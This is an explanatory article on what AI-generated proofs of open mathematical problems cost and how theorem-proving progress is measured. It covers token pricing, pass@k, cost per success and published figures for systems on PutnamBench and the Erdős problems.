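# The inference cost of machine-generated research mathematics, and how progress in automated theorem proving is measured

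## What is machine-generated research mathematics, and why ask what it costs?

Machine-generated research mathematics is an AI system's answer to a question left open in the literature. The answer may be a proof, a disproof, or a construction such as a counterexample. People usually choose the question, often steer the work, and sometimes rewrite the result. Most such results since 2025 have come from large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The computing bills range from a few hundred dollars to millions. The inference cost of a result is the cost of running an already trained model on the task, excluding training.

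### Competition problems, lemmas and conjectures

Much of the early evidence about machines and mathematics came from competitions. The best known is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for high-school students. The problems need ingenuity, but *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) notes that solutions usually span only a few pages and rely on standard high-school theorems. Every problem has a solution, and a large archive of past problems exists to train on. Competition problems also tend to have a single final answer that a program can score, which *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) gives as one reason progress there has been so visible.

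A research lemma is an intermediate statement that a mathematician needs to prove something larger. In *First Proof* (2026), eleven mathematicians built a test from such statements. They chose ten questions from their own work that they had already answered, each in roughly five pages or less, but whose answers they had not yet put online. A model's answer can therefore be compared with a correct one that no model can have seen in training. For the next round, *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) allowed proofs of up to eight pages and recruited about 30 expert referees. At least one of the four systems they tested earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

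An open problem is one that nobody is known to have solved, and such problems vary widely in difficulty. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, which Thomas Bloom catalogues in an online database. When Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent, on 700 entries marked open, most of the problems it solved turned out to be quite elementary, even though they had stood for decades. One, posed in 1980, was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team. To keep such results in proportion, Feng and colleagues proposed a scale from "negligible novelty" to "landmark breakthrough", and placed three of their own Erdős solutions at the lowest level and a fourth one level higher.

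Famous conjectures, such as the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, are at the far end. Pagel writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems that begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true".

Research mathematics differs from competition mathematics in ways that affect cost. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists five of them. There is no guarantee that a solution exists or that known methods can reach it. A technique that solved one problem often fails on the next. The work is long, and one wrong lemma wastes all the work that depends on it. It is hard to tell whether a partial result is progress. The literature that models learn from contains errors and omits failed attempts. A budget that would almost certainly be enough to solve an olympiad problem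 may therefore produce nothing on an open problem.

### How a language model writes a proof

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 75 English words, so a 6,000-word proof is about 8,000 tokens. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next in a sequence. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Because the draw is random, two runs on the same problem can differ greatly, and one may succeed where the other fails.

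Mathematically, the model is a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary, specified by a very long list of numbers called its parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Inference is the use of the trained model, with the parameters held fixed. A developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over all users, whereas inference, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains, is a variable cost that somebody pays with every use.

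Current models typically reason at length in text before answering. Users do not see these reasoning tokens as part of the answer, but OpenAI bills them at the same rate as visible output, so a two-page proof may have cost far more than the price of two pages of text.

Feng and colleagues gave Gemini Deep Think, the reasoning system underneath Aletheia, orders of magnitude more computing on 30 olympiad-style problems, and accuracy rose substantially before it levelled off. On PhD-level exercises, accuracy levelled off at a much lower level. They concluded that extra computing alone would not be enough for research mathematics, so in Aletheia they had one component write a solution, another look for flaws in it, and a third revise it. The process repeats until the checker approves the solution or the attempts reach a set limit. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the PhD-level exercises, and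 more than 82% of those answers were correct.

### Proofs in prose and proofs in Lean

Aletheia writes its proofs in English, as human mathematicians do. Such a natural-language or informal proof is only as reliable as its readers. The referees whom Abouzaid and colleagues recruited kept finding the same fault in machine proofs: the routine parts in meticulous detail, and the hardest step waved through as a "standard argument". Nor do other models reliably catch the mistakes. Liu and two co-authors put an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, through twelve rounds of checking by leading models, which turned up no error. A specialised checking program, OSVerify, then did. (Liu helped to develop OSVerify, so the example comes from an interested party, but the twelve clean reports on a faulty draft are telling either way.)

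A formal proof removes most of this doubt. Its author, human or machine, writes both the theorem and every step of the argument in a language so exact that a computer can check them. The most widely used is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite* contains Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, here spread over three lines:

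```
theorem exists_infinite_primes
  (n : ℕ) :
  ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p
```

The top line gives the theorem a name. The middle line means "let n be any natural number". The bottom line is the claim that there exists (∃) a number p such that n is at most p and (∧) p is prime. The word "infinite" occurs only in the name, which does not affect what Lean checks. A human reader has to recognize that if every n has a prime at or above it, there are infinitely many primes.

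The proof that follows takes nine lines. It multiplies all the numbers from 1 to n, adds 1, and takes p to be the smallest factor of the result other than 1, which is prime. If p were no larger than n, it would divide both the product and the product plus 1, so it would also divide their difference, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so p must be larger than n. The proof justifies these steps by citing theorems that Lean has already checked, such as the fact that such a factor is always prime.

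Those theorems are in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counted 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, and 770 contributors. Lean, which is not itself AI, turns a proof into an explicit chain of logical steps and, as Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes, passes that chain to a small trusted program called the kernel. Lean suits machine-written mathematics well because readers who trust the kernel don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Translating a statement and its proof into such a language is called formalisation, or autoformalisation when AI does it.

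The kernel checks the statement as written, which may differ from the one its writer intended. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran their system on a public collection of conjectures in Lean. Grigori Perelman had proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2003, but the system disproved the collection's version of it, which lacked a hypothesis. Such errors are called misformalisations, and only a reader who understands both the intended statement and the Lean version can rule them out. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is worth having. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that it will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

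### Harness, attempt and pass@k

A language model by itself only continues text. To search the literature, run a calculation or submit a file to Lean, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to work. Liu uses the common definition of an agent as a model plus a harness. In the h1 system, the model edits a Lean file, and after each edit the harness compiles the file and returns any error messages. If the model submits a proof that fails the final check, the harness has the work so far summarized and restarts the model from that summary. The loop ends when a proof is accepted or the budget runs out.

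An attempt is one run of a system on one problem, but the amount of work in an attempt is not standardized. Moalla and colleagues compare two published systems for proving theorems in Lean. A single attempt by Goedel-Architect allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan, while one by AxProverBase allows 50 rounds of work by an agent. In h1, a successful attempt could last up to 95 hours.

Researchers commonly report results as pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves in at least one of k independent attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likens a larger k to more "shots on goal". If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. More attempts don't help if p is zero, but a system with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance over ten attempts. A system that scores 65% at pass@10 can therefore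 be far weaker than one that scores 65% at pass@1, and its failed attempts also cost money.

### From classical provers to the results of 2026

Mathematicians first used computers in proofs to check cases. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice for any flat map, by reducing it to a finite number of cases and checking those by machine. Twenty years later William McCune's program EQP settled a question in algebra, open since the 1930s, by searching exhaustively through equations. Formal proof developed over the same period, but the work was slow and mostly done by people. Rothgang's list of milestones in formal proof includes the four colour theorem in 2005 and Kepler's conjecture on the packing of spheres in 2014.

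Researchers began applying machine learning to theorem proving in about 2016, at first to suggest the next step to a formal prover. By 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached the silver-medal standard at the IMO. Mathematicians were startled in July 2025, when general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems, with proofs written in plain prose. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* records the caution at the time that olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers.

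That caution did not last long. In January 2026 models were solving minor Erdős problems, which Liu calls low-hanging fruit. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, a result that many mathematicians thought worthy of a top journal. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed in July, and in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He found it with the company's model Claude, and it runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities verified the proof. No human has read all of it. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), people were mocking such models only a few years earlier because they could not reliably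 multiply.

### Why the cost matters

The cost of machine-generated proofs matters because it affects how much they will change mathematics, though it has no bearing on whether a theorem is true. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems. If one serious attempt at each problem cost $1 million, the whole list would cost $700 million, which no mathematics department could afford. At $100 per problem, it would cost $70,000, which is within reach of an ordinary research grant. At that price, machine-generated proofs could change how mathematicians work instead of being occasional events. The mathematician Terence Tao had the cheap case in mind when he told Quanta Magazine that with these tools "you can solve thousands of problems at once" and study the outcomes statistically.

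The cost of machine-generated mathematics varies from case to case and over time. Early in 2026, a 23-year-old settled Erdős Problem 1196, which had been open for 60 years, with the help of ChatGPT and Lean. The Simons Foundation puts the computing time at just over 80 minutes. By contrast, Abouzaid and colleagues found that academic teams could improve on a commercial model's output by building a harness around it, but only "at a substantial financial cost". Epoch AI gives the hypothetical example of a task that costs $50,000 when a machine first completes it. If costs fell tenfold a year, the fastest pace Epoch AI considers plausible, the same task would cost $500 two years later.

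The unit cost of machine-generated mathematics depends on what is counted. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from about 4,000 attempted problems and fall into 372 families of related results. Whatever the total cost, the cost per family is more than ten times the cost per problem attempted. Neither figure includes the cost of having mathematicians check the output.

Some forecasters have included a cost limit in their predictions. "A machine will prove this theorem by 2030" can come true through an enormous effort by one company. A limit on the proof's cost makes the forecast also a claim about how many other people could do the same.

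## How is the cost of a machine proof calculated?

The cost of a machine proof is the total price of the model calls that went into finding it. A call is one exchange with a model through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. Developers such as OpenAI and Google charge for every token in a call, at listed prices. Published figures for the cost of a proof differ widely, partly because they include different calls.

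### From tokens to a bill

Most price lists have separate rates for new input, cached input and output. New input is text that the model reads for the first time. Cached input is text that it read in a recent call. The provider stores the results of that reading and charges less to reuse them. Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning.

```
cost of a call = new input tokens    × input price
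               + cached input tokens × cached price
               + output tokens       × output price
```

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Moalla and colleagues used the launch prices of July 2026, which were $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, the corresponding prices they used were $0.14, $0.0028 and $0.28. Output therefore cost 60 times as much as cached input for Sol and 100 times as much for Flash. Some providers' prices have more components. Anthropic also charges for placing text in the cache, and Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro for calls with more than 200,000 tokens of input.

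Cached input matters because a model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time. An agent may make hundreds of calls in one attempt. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to GPT-5.6 Sol, each adding 1,000 tokens of new input, such as error messages from Lean, and 1,000 tokens of output. In the last call the model rereads 198,000 tokens of earlier text, and over the whole attempt it rereads 9.9 million. If all of this comes from the cache, it costs $4.95. The new input costs $0.50 and the output $3.00, for a total of $8.45, compared with $53 without the cache. Output makes up 1% of the tokens but 36% of the $8.45, so a total token count is a poor guide to cost. Cost also grows faster than the number of calls, because with 200 calls instead of 100, the model would reread about four times as much.

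Researchers often calculate an API-equivalent cost by multiplying their recorded token use by public prices, whatever they actually paid. This makes systems easier to compare, but its accuracy depends on the records. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Library* that the logs of one long run held 8,514 records of only 3,804 messages. Counting the duplicates would have raised the cost from $438 to $1,141. Moalla and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on local computers that kept no record of cache use, so they inferred a figure of 92% from how much of each prompt repeated earlier ones. At DeepSeek's prices, that inference lowers the calculated input cost by about nine-tenths.

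The cost of a proof also depends on whether the model is billed by subscription or through the API. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues ran their system, Theo, on a $200-a-month Claude subscription. Proving 32 competition problems used about $150 of it, or just under $5 per problem. At API prices, the same tokens would have cost $939, or $29 per problem. The team advertises the $5 figure, which is what a subscriber would pay. The $29 figure is more useful for comparing systems, because the difference comes from Anthropic's pricing, not from how much computing Theo needs.

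### Cost per attempt, per problem and per success

A campaign is everything that a team runs on a chosen set of problems. Its cost, C, is the sum over all problems, all attempts on each problem and all calls in each attempt. If the campaign makes A attempts on N problems and solves S of them, there are three natural averages:

```
cost per attempt = C / A
cost per problem = C / N
cost per success = C / S
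```

The solve rate is S / N. Dividing the cost per problem by the solve rate cancels the N and leaves C / S, so

```
cost per success = cost per problem / solve rate
```

Suppose that a system spends $300 on each of 353 open problems and solves nine. The total cost is $105,900, and the solve rate is 2.5%. Each solution therefore costs about $11,800, or 39 times the amount spent per problem. This figure is sensitive to small changes in the number of solutions because there are so few. One more would lower it to $10,600, and one fewer would raise it to $13,200.

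Some authors instead average over the solved problems alone. In this example, they could truthfully report a computing cost of $300 per solution. That figure leaves out the $103,200 spent on the other 344 problems, which nobody could have saved without knowing in advance which nine the system would solve.

The cost per problem depends on how failures are counted. In *Goedel-Architect*, Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) spent $294 on API calls to run their system once on each of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate competition problems stated in Lean. It solved 508, at a cost of $0.44 per problem attempted or $0.58 per problem solved. They also report $0.21 per solved problem, which includes only the spending on those 508. The average for the other 164 problems was $1.14, so failures accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total cost.

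Costs are higher on harder problems. For h1's runs on five open Erdős problems, Moalla and colleagues report a mean cost per run of $121 for successful runs and $138 for all runs. Since 82.5% of the runs succeeded, the cost per success was about $167. A reader who saw these three figures in separate papers might think they described different systems.

### Budget caps and parallel attempts

Researchers cap spending on each problem because a system could otherwise run indefinitely on one it cannot solve. Actual spending may be far below the cap. For example, the developers of Numina-Lean-Agent allowed $1,000 for the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition but did not report how much they spent. When Moalla and colleagues write that h1 needed only $81.52 for the same problem, they are comparing h1's actual cost with Numina-Lean-Agent's cap.

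Moalla and colleagues define the effect of a cap as follows. Let cᵢ be everything the system spent on problem i, and aᵢ what it had spent when the checker accepted a proof (infinity if that never happened). For a cap of B dollars:

```
problems solved = number of problems with aᵢ ≤ B
cost per problem = (1/N) × Σ min(cᵢ, B)
```

Suppose a system solves one problem after spending $4 and another after $30, and gives up on a third after $100. With a cap of $10 per problem, it would have solved one problem for $4 + $10 + $10 = $24. With a cap of $50, it would have solved two for $84, or $42 per success. With a cap of $100, it solves the same two for $134, or $67 per success. One run with a high cap therefore gives the results for every lower cap. Plotting the number of solved problems against the cap produces a cost-success curve, which is more informative than any single average.

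Such curves usually flatten because the easy problems are solved first. Logical Intelligence raised its spending cap in steps when it ran its prover, Aleph, on PutnamBench. In the first run, with a $100 cap, Aleph solved 500 problems at about $23 each (Logical Intelligence, *aleph prover*, 2025). The company then allowed $300 for each remaining problem and used more expensive models, which added 137 solutions at an average of $168 (*Aleph prover*, 2025). A $1,000 cap brought 31 more at $349 each (*Aleph prover*, 2026). The last four problems cost about $1,080 each, going by the totals in the final *Aleph prover* report (2026). The later averages mostly include earlier failed attempts on the same problems.

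Parallel attempts need a rule of their own. A team may start several attempts at once and stop them all when one succeeds. If the researchers instead let every attempt run to its end, they have to estimate what stopping would have saved. Moalla and colleagues do this with a simple formula. Let cᵢⱼ be the full cost of attempt j on problem i, and sᵢ the cost of the cheapest successful attempt. Then

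```
cost of problem i = Σⱼ min(cᵢⱼ, sᵢ)
```

The estimate counts the cost of each attempt only up to the cost of the cheapest successful one. If three attempts would cost $200, $350 and $500 to finish, and the first two succeed, the estimate is 3 × $200 = $600. Letting all three finish would cost $1,050.

They applied the formula to the last two PutnamBench problems that h1 had not solved with GPT-5.5. Eight attempts on each produced seven proofs of one and one of the other. The estimated cost was $5,839 with stopping, almost as much as the whole campaign before it, and $7,939 without. This raised the average cost across all 672 problems from $9.17 to $17.86 with stopping, or $20.99 without. The formula is exact only if all attempts cost money at the same rate. In practice, some will have cost more than sᵢ when the first proof arrives and others less, so the true saving could be larger or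 smaller.

### Published costs on PutnamBench

PutnamBench is the best place to see how cost accounting differs, because so many teams have used it. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), which introduced AxProverBase, includes a January 2026 copy of the benchmark's leaderboard. The leaderboard has no common unit for budgets, which are listed in dollars, days of chip time, numbers of attempts or tool calls, and in one case only as "MEDIUM".

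The table below gives the main published figures, and its last column shows the cost per success calculated from them. The benchmark had 660 problems until the 2025 competition added twelve.

| System | Solved | Published cost | What it covers | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect, one attempt | 508 of 672 | $294 in total | Whole campaign | $0.58 |
| Goedel-Architect, up to four attempts, guided by prose proofs | 597 of 672 | $985.67 in total | Whole campaign | $1.65 |
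| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 of 672 | $1.08 per problem | API-equivalent estimate, failures included | $1.21 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | 672 of 672 | $17.86 per problem | API-equivalent, with stopping on two problems | $17.86 |
| AxProverBase with Claude Opus 4.5 | About 55% of 672 | $8,467 in total | Whole campaign | About $23 |
| Theo | 32 of 32 in a random sample | $29 per problem | API-equivalent; about $5 by subscription | $29 |
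| Humanfia, an agent loop, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 672 of 672 | $44.50 per problem | Developer's figure | $44.50 |
| Aleph, first run | 500 of 660 | $23 per solved problem | Successes only | About $55 if each failure cost $100 |
| Aleph, all runs | 672 of 672 | $73.98 per solved problem | Failures included, with exceptions | $73.98 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | About $169 per problem | Outside estimate from chip time | About $190 if every problem used its full budget |
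| Hilbert | 462 of 660 | $39 or $244 per problem | Outside estimates from successful proofs in another run | Unknown |

Much of the threefold increase in Aleph's cost between its first run and its last comes from a change in accounting, shown in the table's fourth column. The $23 for the first run leaves out 160 failures. If each of them used its full $100, the run cost about $27,700, or $55 per success. The $73.98 for the last run includes failures, and because Aleph solved every problem, it is both the cost per problem and the cost per success.

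The exception is 28 problems in which Aleph found that the Lean statement did not match the English one and proposed a correction. Logical Intelligence does not count attempts made before the correction. Based on the caps in force at the time, the omitted spending was at most about $7,700, or $11 per problem overall. That money was spent, though it is debatable whether a prover's cost should include work on statements that other people got wrong.

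When a paper reports chip time, converting it to money requires a price for the chip. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a system from the Chinese company ByteDance with a budget of ten days per problem on an H20, an Nvidia chip. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues converted this to about $169 by assuming that an H20 rents for $0.70 an hour. The estimate is proportional to that rent, and it is too high if ten days is the limit rather than the average. *Seed-Prover 1.5* also lists Google DeepMind's AlphaProof at 500 days per problem on a TPU, Google's own chip. The two chips differ in speed and price, so AlphaProof is not necessarily 50 times as expensive.

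Hilbert, built by researchers at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, is the hardest to price. It first tries to prove a theorem outright. If that fails, it splits the theorem into smaller claims and repeats the process on each (*Hilbert*, 2025), so the work per problem varies enormously. Moalla and colleagues point out that Hilbert's developers did not track computing use in the run that solved 70% of the benchmark. They tracked it only in a separate run that made one attempt per problem and solved 55.9%. For that run, according to Chung and colleagues, the developers reported computing use only for successful proofs.

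Both outside estimates are based on that smaller run, but they differ by a factor of six. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues estimated $39 per successful proof. They started from 24.4 million tokens per proof and assumed that 64% of them went through Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a blended price of $2.50 per million. They counted the remaining tokens as free because they came from a second model running on local computers. Chung and colleagues estimated $244, which is exactly what 24.4 million tokens cost at $10 per million, Google's list price for Gemini 2.5 Pro's output, so they appear to have priced every token as output. For this run, the first estimate is probably too low and the second too high. Chung and colleagues consider $244 an underestimate for the run that solved 70%, which made many more attempts.

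The difference affects Chung and colleagues' headline claim that Goedel-Architect costs up to 500 times less than comparable open systems. They compare $0.44 with $244. Using $39 instead of $244 would make the factor about 90. Goedel-Architect is much cheaper either way, but the factor of 500 doesn't deserve much weight.

Even when cost per success is calculated consistently, it can mislead if systems solve different numbers of problems. Goedel-Architect stopped working on the hardest quarter of the benchmark after spending about a dollar on each problem, while Aleph spent more than $1,000 on some. It is fairer to compare their costs at the same number of problems solved. Goedel-Architect solved about 500 problems for $294, and Aleph solved as many for roughly $27,700, assuming its failed attempts used their full budgets. Aleph still cost more than 90 times as much, though Goedel-Architect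 came half a year later and used a much cheaper model.

### What the figures leave out

Inference cost by definition excludes the cost of training the model. This matters little for a general model such as GPT-5.5, because mathematicians are a small share of its users. It matters more for Seed-Prover 1.5, which ByteDance trained specifically to write Lean proofs, because the training cost can be spread over few other uses.

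A campaign total also excludes the work that led up to the campaign. Chung and colleagues' $294 covered one evaluation of a finished system, but not earlier versions or experiments such as running nine difficult problems 4 to 12 times each without success. Failed projects are less likely to lead to a paper, and averages omit the costs of unpublished projects.

Every team faces the same problems on a benchmark, but someone has to choose which open problems to attempt. A good choice lowers the cost per success without any improvement in the system. Suppose a mathematician had first removed half of the 353 problems in the example as hopeless, while keeping all nine that the system could solve. The cost per success would have fallen from $11,800 to about $5,900, a figure that would not include the mathematician's time.

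The same is true of other human work. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues had experts check that each formal statement of a research theorem matched the original, and Logical Intelligence checked all 28 of Aleph's corrections by hand. For proofs in prose, checking can be a large part of the cost. If the system in the example had produced 60 plausible proofs, nine of them would have been correct in this scenario. If each of the 60 took ten hours to check at $100 an hour, checking would add $60,000 to the campaign's cost, or about $6,700 per correct proof.

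API-equivalent figures also leave out the cost of the computers that run Lean. These are cheap compared with the chips that run language models, but a hard problem can require many calls to Lean. Aleph made 37,061 on one PutnamBench problem.

Finally, a list price is what a customer pays, which may be well above or below the provider's computing cost because it reflects a profit margin or a subsidy. It can also change when the amount of computing doesn't. Moalla and colleagues would have preferred to count arithmetic operations, but developers of closed models rarely disclose enough information to do so. A laboratory that runs its own model pays for chips and electricity and gives up what the chips could have earned from other work. If it has never sold the model, there is no list price, and outsiders can only guess at the cost from the prices of similar models.

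## What have machine solutions to open problems cost?

Published costs for machine solutions to open problems range from about $10 to several million dollars. Part of this gap comes from differences in what is counted, since most of the low figures exclude failed attempts and the high ones include at least some of them.

### AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős problems

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean. The researchers ran it on all 353 open Erdős problems that volunteers had stated in Lean by early February 2026, without selecting the promising ones. It solved nine, "at the per-problem cost of a few hundred dollars".

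In the full version of the system, ten agents work on a problem at once. Each agent uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to edit a partial proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. The agents save their partial proofs in a shared pool, a cheaper model ranks them, and later sessions usually start from the most promising ones. An agent can also use AlphaProof, DeepMind's older olympiad prover, to fill a small gap in a proof. A search ended when it found a proof or after 3,000 sessions.

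The "per-problem cost" is the cost of a successful run on a problem that the system had already solved. After the main search, Tsoukalas and colleagues reran the full system and three simpler versions on the nine solved problems, and calculated what the successful runs would have cost at Google's list prices. They acknowledge that this leaves out the search over all 353 problems, which they call "a significant computational investment".

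The figure also leaves out failures on the nine problems. For the simplest version, the team made 100 attempts at each problem and sorted them into groups of ten. A group succeeded if any of its attempts did, and its cost was the total its ten attempts had spent by the time the first proof arrived. The figure therefore includes failed attempts in successful groups but excludes groups in which every attempt failed. On some problems, certain versions succeeded only once in ten tries. If each of those tries cost $300, the cost per success would be $3,000.

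The dollar figures also exclude AlphaProof's computing, which cost about $60 per problem. Costs varied widely among the nine problems. One, about splitting a set of whole numbers in two, cost less than $25 on average with every version tested, while another cost up to about $1,000.

The cost of the whole campaign is unknown, but published figures allow a rough estimate. If the system had spent $300 on each of the 353 problems, as in the earlier worked example, each solution would have cost about $11,800. AlphaProof would have added $2,400. The real figure was probably higher, because failed searches ran to the limit of 3,000 sessions while successful ones stopped early.

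The cost per problem also depends on what counts as a solution. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out that the nine Lean statements belong to only seven Erdős problems, because some problems have several parts. They consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. Dividing the same $105,900 by four gives about $26,500 per problem.

### Integer sequences at $10 each

The figure of a few hundred dollars applies only to the Erdős problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran AlphaProof Nexus on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which lists sequences of whole numbers with known and suspected facts about them. It proved 44. The team later told Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI that these had cost roughly $10 each on average and about $50 for the hardest few (*OEIS Open*, 2026).

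Adamczewski then gave the same 492 conjectures to ordinary language models with a simple harness and a cap of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them (30%) at an average of $10 each, and GPT-5.5 settled about a quarter at an average of $6. These averages also cover only successes. If each of Opus's 345 failures used its full $50, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per success, and failures accounted for more than 90% of the spending.

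One of the more expensive results, at $56, was a counterexample to a 2013 conjecture by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun. Sun had asked how far one must go through the numbers 2ᵏ − k, starting at k = 1, before every possible remainder on division by n has appeared. He conjectured an upper limit based on the n-th prime number. A model found that the limit fails at n = 550,172 and proved it in Lean. The result is new, but probably few people had tried to find it. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

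### Sixty-eight harder problems

Adamczewski and Bloom give the fullest accounts of what it cost to solve open problems that mathematicians care about. Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, chose 68 conjectures whose solution by a human would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a cap of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

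At $300 per attempt, two solutions in 68 attempts come to roughly $10,000 each, more than 40 times what the successful attempts cost. The actual cost was higher because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the researchers' software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572, so the 68 attempts together cost about $37,000. One of them produced a third solution, for $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom excluded from the score because it went over the cap. With that solution included, the average cost was about $12,400 per solution.

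The third solution disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and the largest of the first n is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra proved that no fixed fraction works.

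Adamczewski and Bloom went on to make many more attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. The table shows every success.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or more than $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. Most of the rest went on Astra's 172 attempts at 56 conjectures it did not solve. A company that announced only the five solutions and counted only the cheapest successful run for each could have reported an average cost of $317.

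### The unit-distance disproof and the ten results of August

Company announcements rarely include this kind of detail. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine describes the disproof as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

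An outside estimate put the computing for the disproof at under $1,000, but even if that is right, it covers only one run. OpenAI found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model, and Adamczewski notes that announcements like this one do not disclose which other problems the model attempted. Without knowing how many there were, nobody outside the company can calculate a cost per success. The estimate also leaves out turning the proof into Lean. The original was 18 pages long, and according to Epoch AI a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

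On 1 August OpenAI released ten more results, from an internal version of Astra. They include better limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much of a group's structure survives in an algebra built from it. Liu records that all ten came with Lean certificates.

Commentators disagreed about the cost of these results. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each one. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a price of roughly $2,000, at GPT-5.6 Sol's API rates, for the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". This wording means that the $2,000 covers all ten problems, an average of about $200 each. At Sol's output price of $30 per million tokens, $2,000 buys at most 67 million output tokens, or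 6.7 million per problem, which is about five million words of reasoning.

Several things could raise the figure:

- Astra later went on sale at about twice Sol's prices, which would make the total about $4,000.
- OpenAI counted the tokens needed to find the solutions. People then wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model translated the arguments into Lean. The $2,000 doesn't include this work.
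- OpenAI described the ten as a selection and did not report how many problems the model had failed to solve. Willison made the same complaint.

Failed attempts could matter most. If Astra had attempted 100 problems at $200 each and solved ten, each success would have cost $2,000. If it had attempted 1,000 and still solved ten, each would have cost $20,000. The higher figure would not be surprising, since Adamczewski and Bloom found that a similar model cost about $10,000 per success on problems that Bloom had chosen without knowing which ones the model could solve.

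### The October release

OpenAI disclosed more about its failures in its release of 6 October. The 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families, came from about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of the company's chatbot.

The three hours are an average over results, so they leave out the problems that produced none. To include them, let r be the cost of an average failure divided by the cost of an average success. Treating each family as one solved problem leaves 4,000 − 372 = 3,628 failures, so

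```
cost per result = 3 hours × (1 + r × 3,628 / 372)
```

If failures took as many hours as successes, r is 1 and the number of hours per result is 10.75 times as high, or about 32. If OpenAI gave up on unpromising problems early and r was a quarter, each result took about 10 hours. If failures took twice as many hours as successes, each result took about 62 hours.

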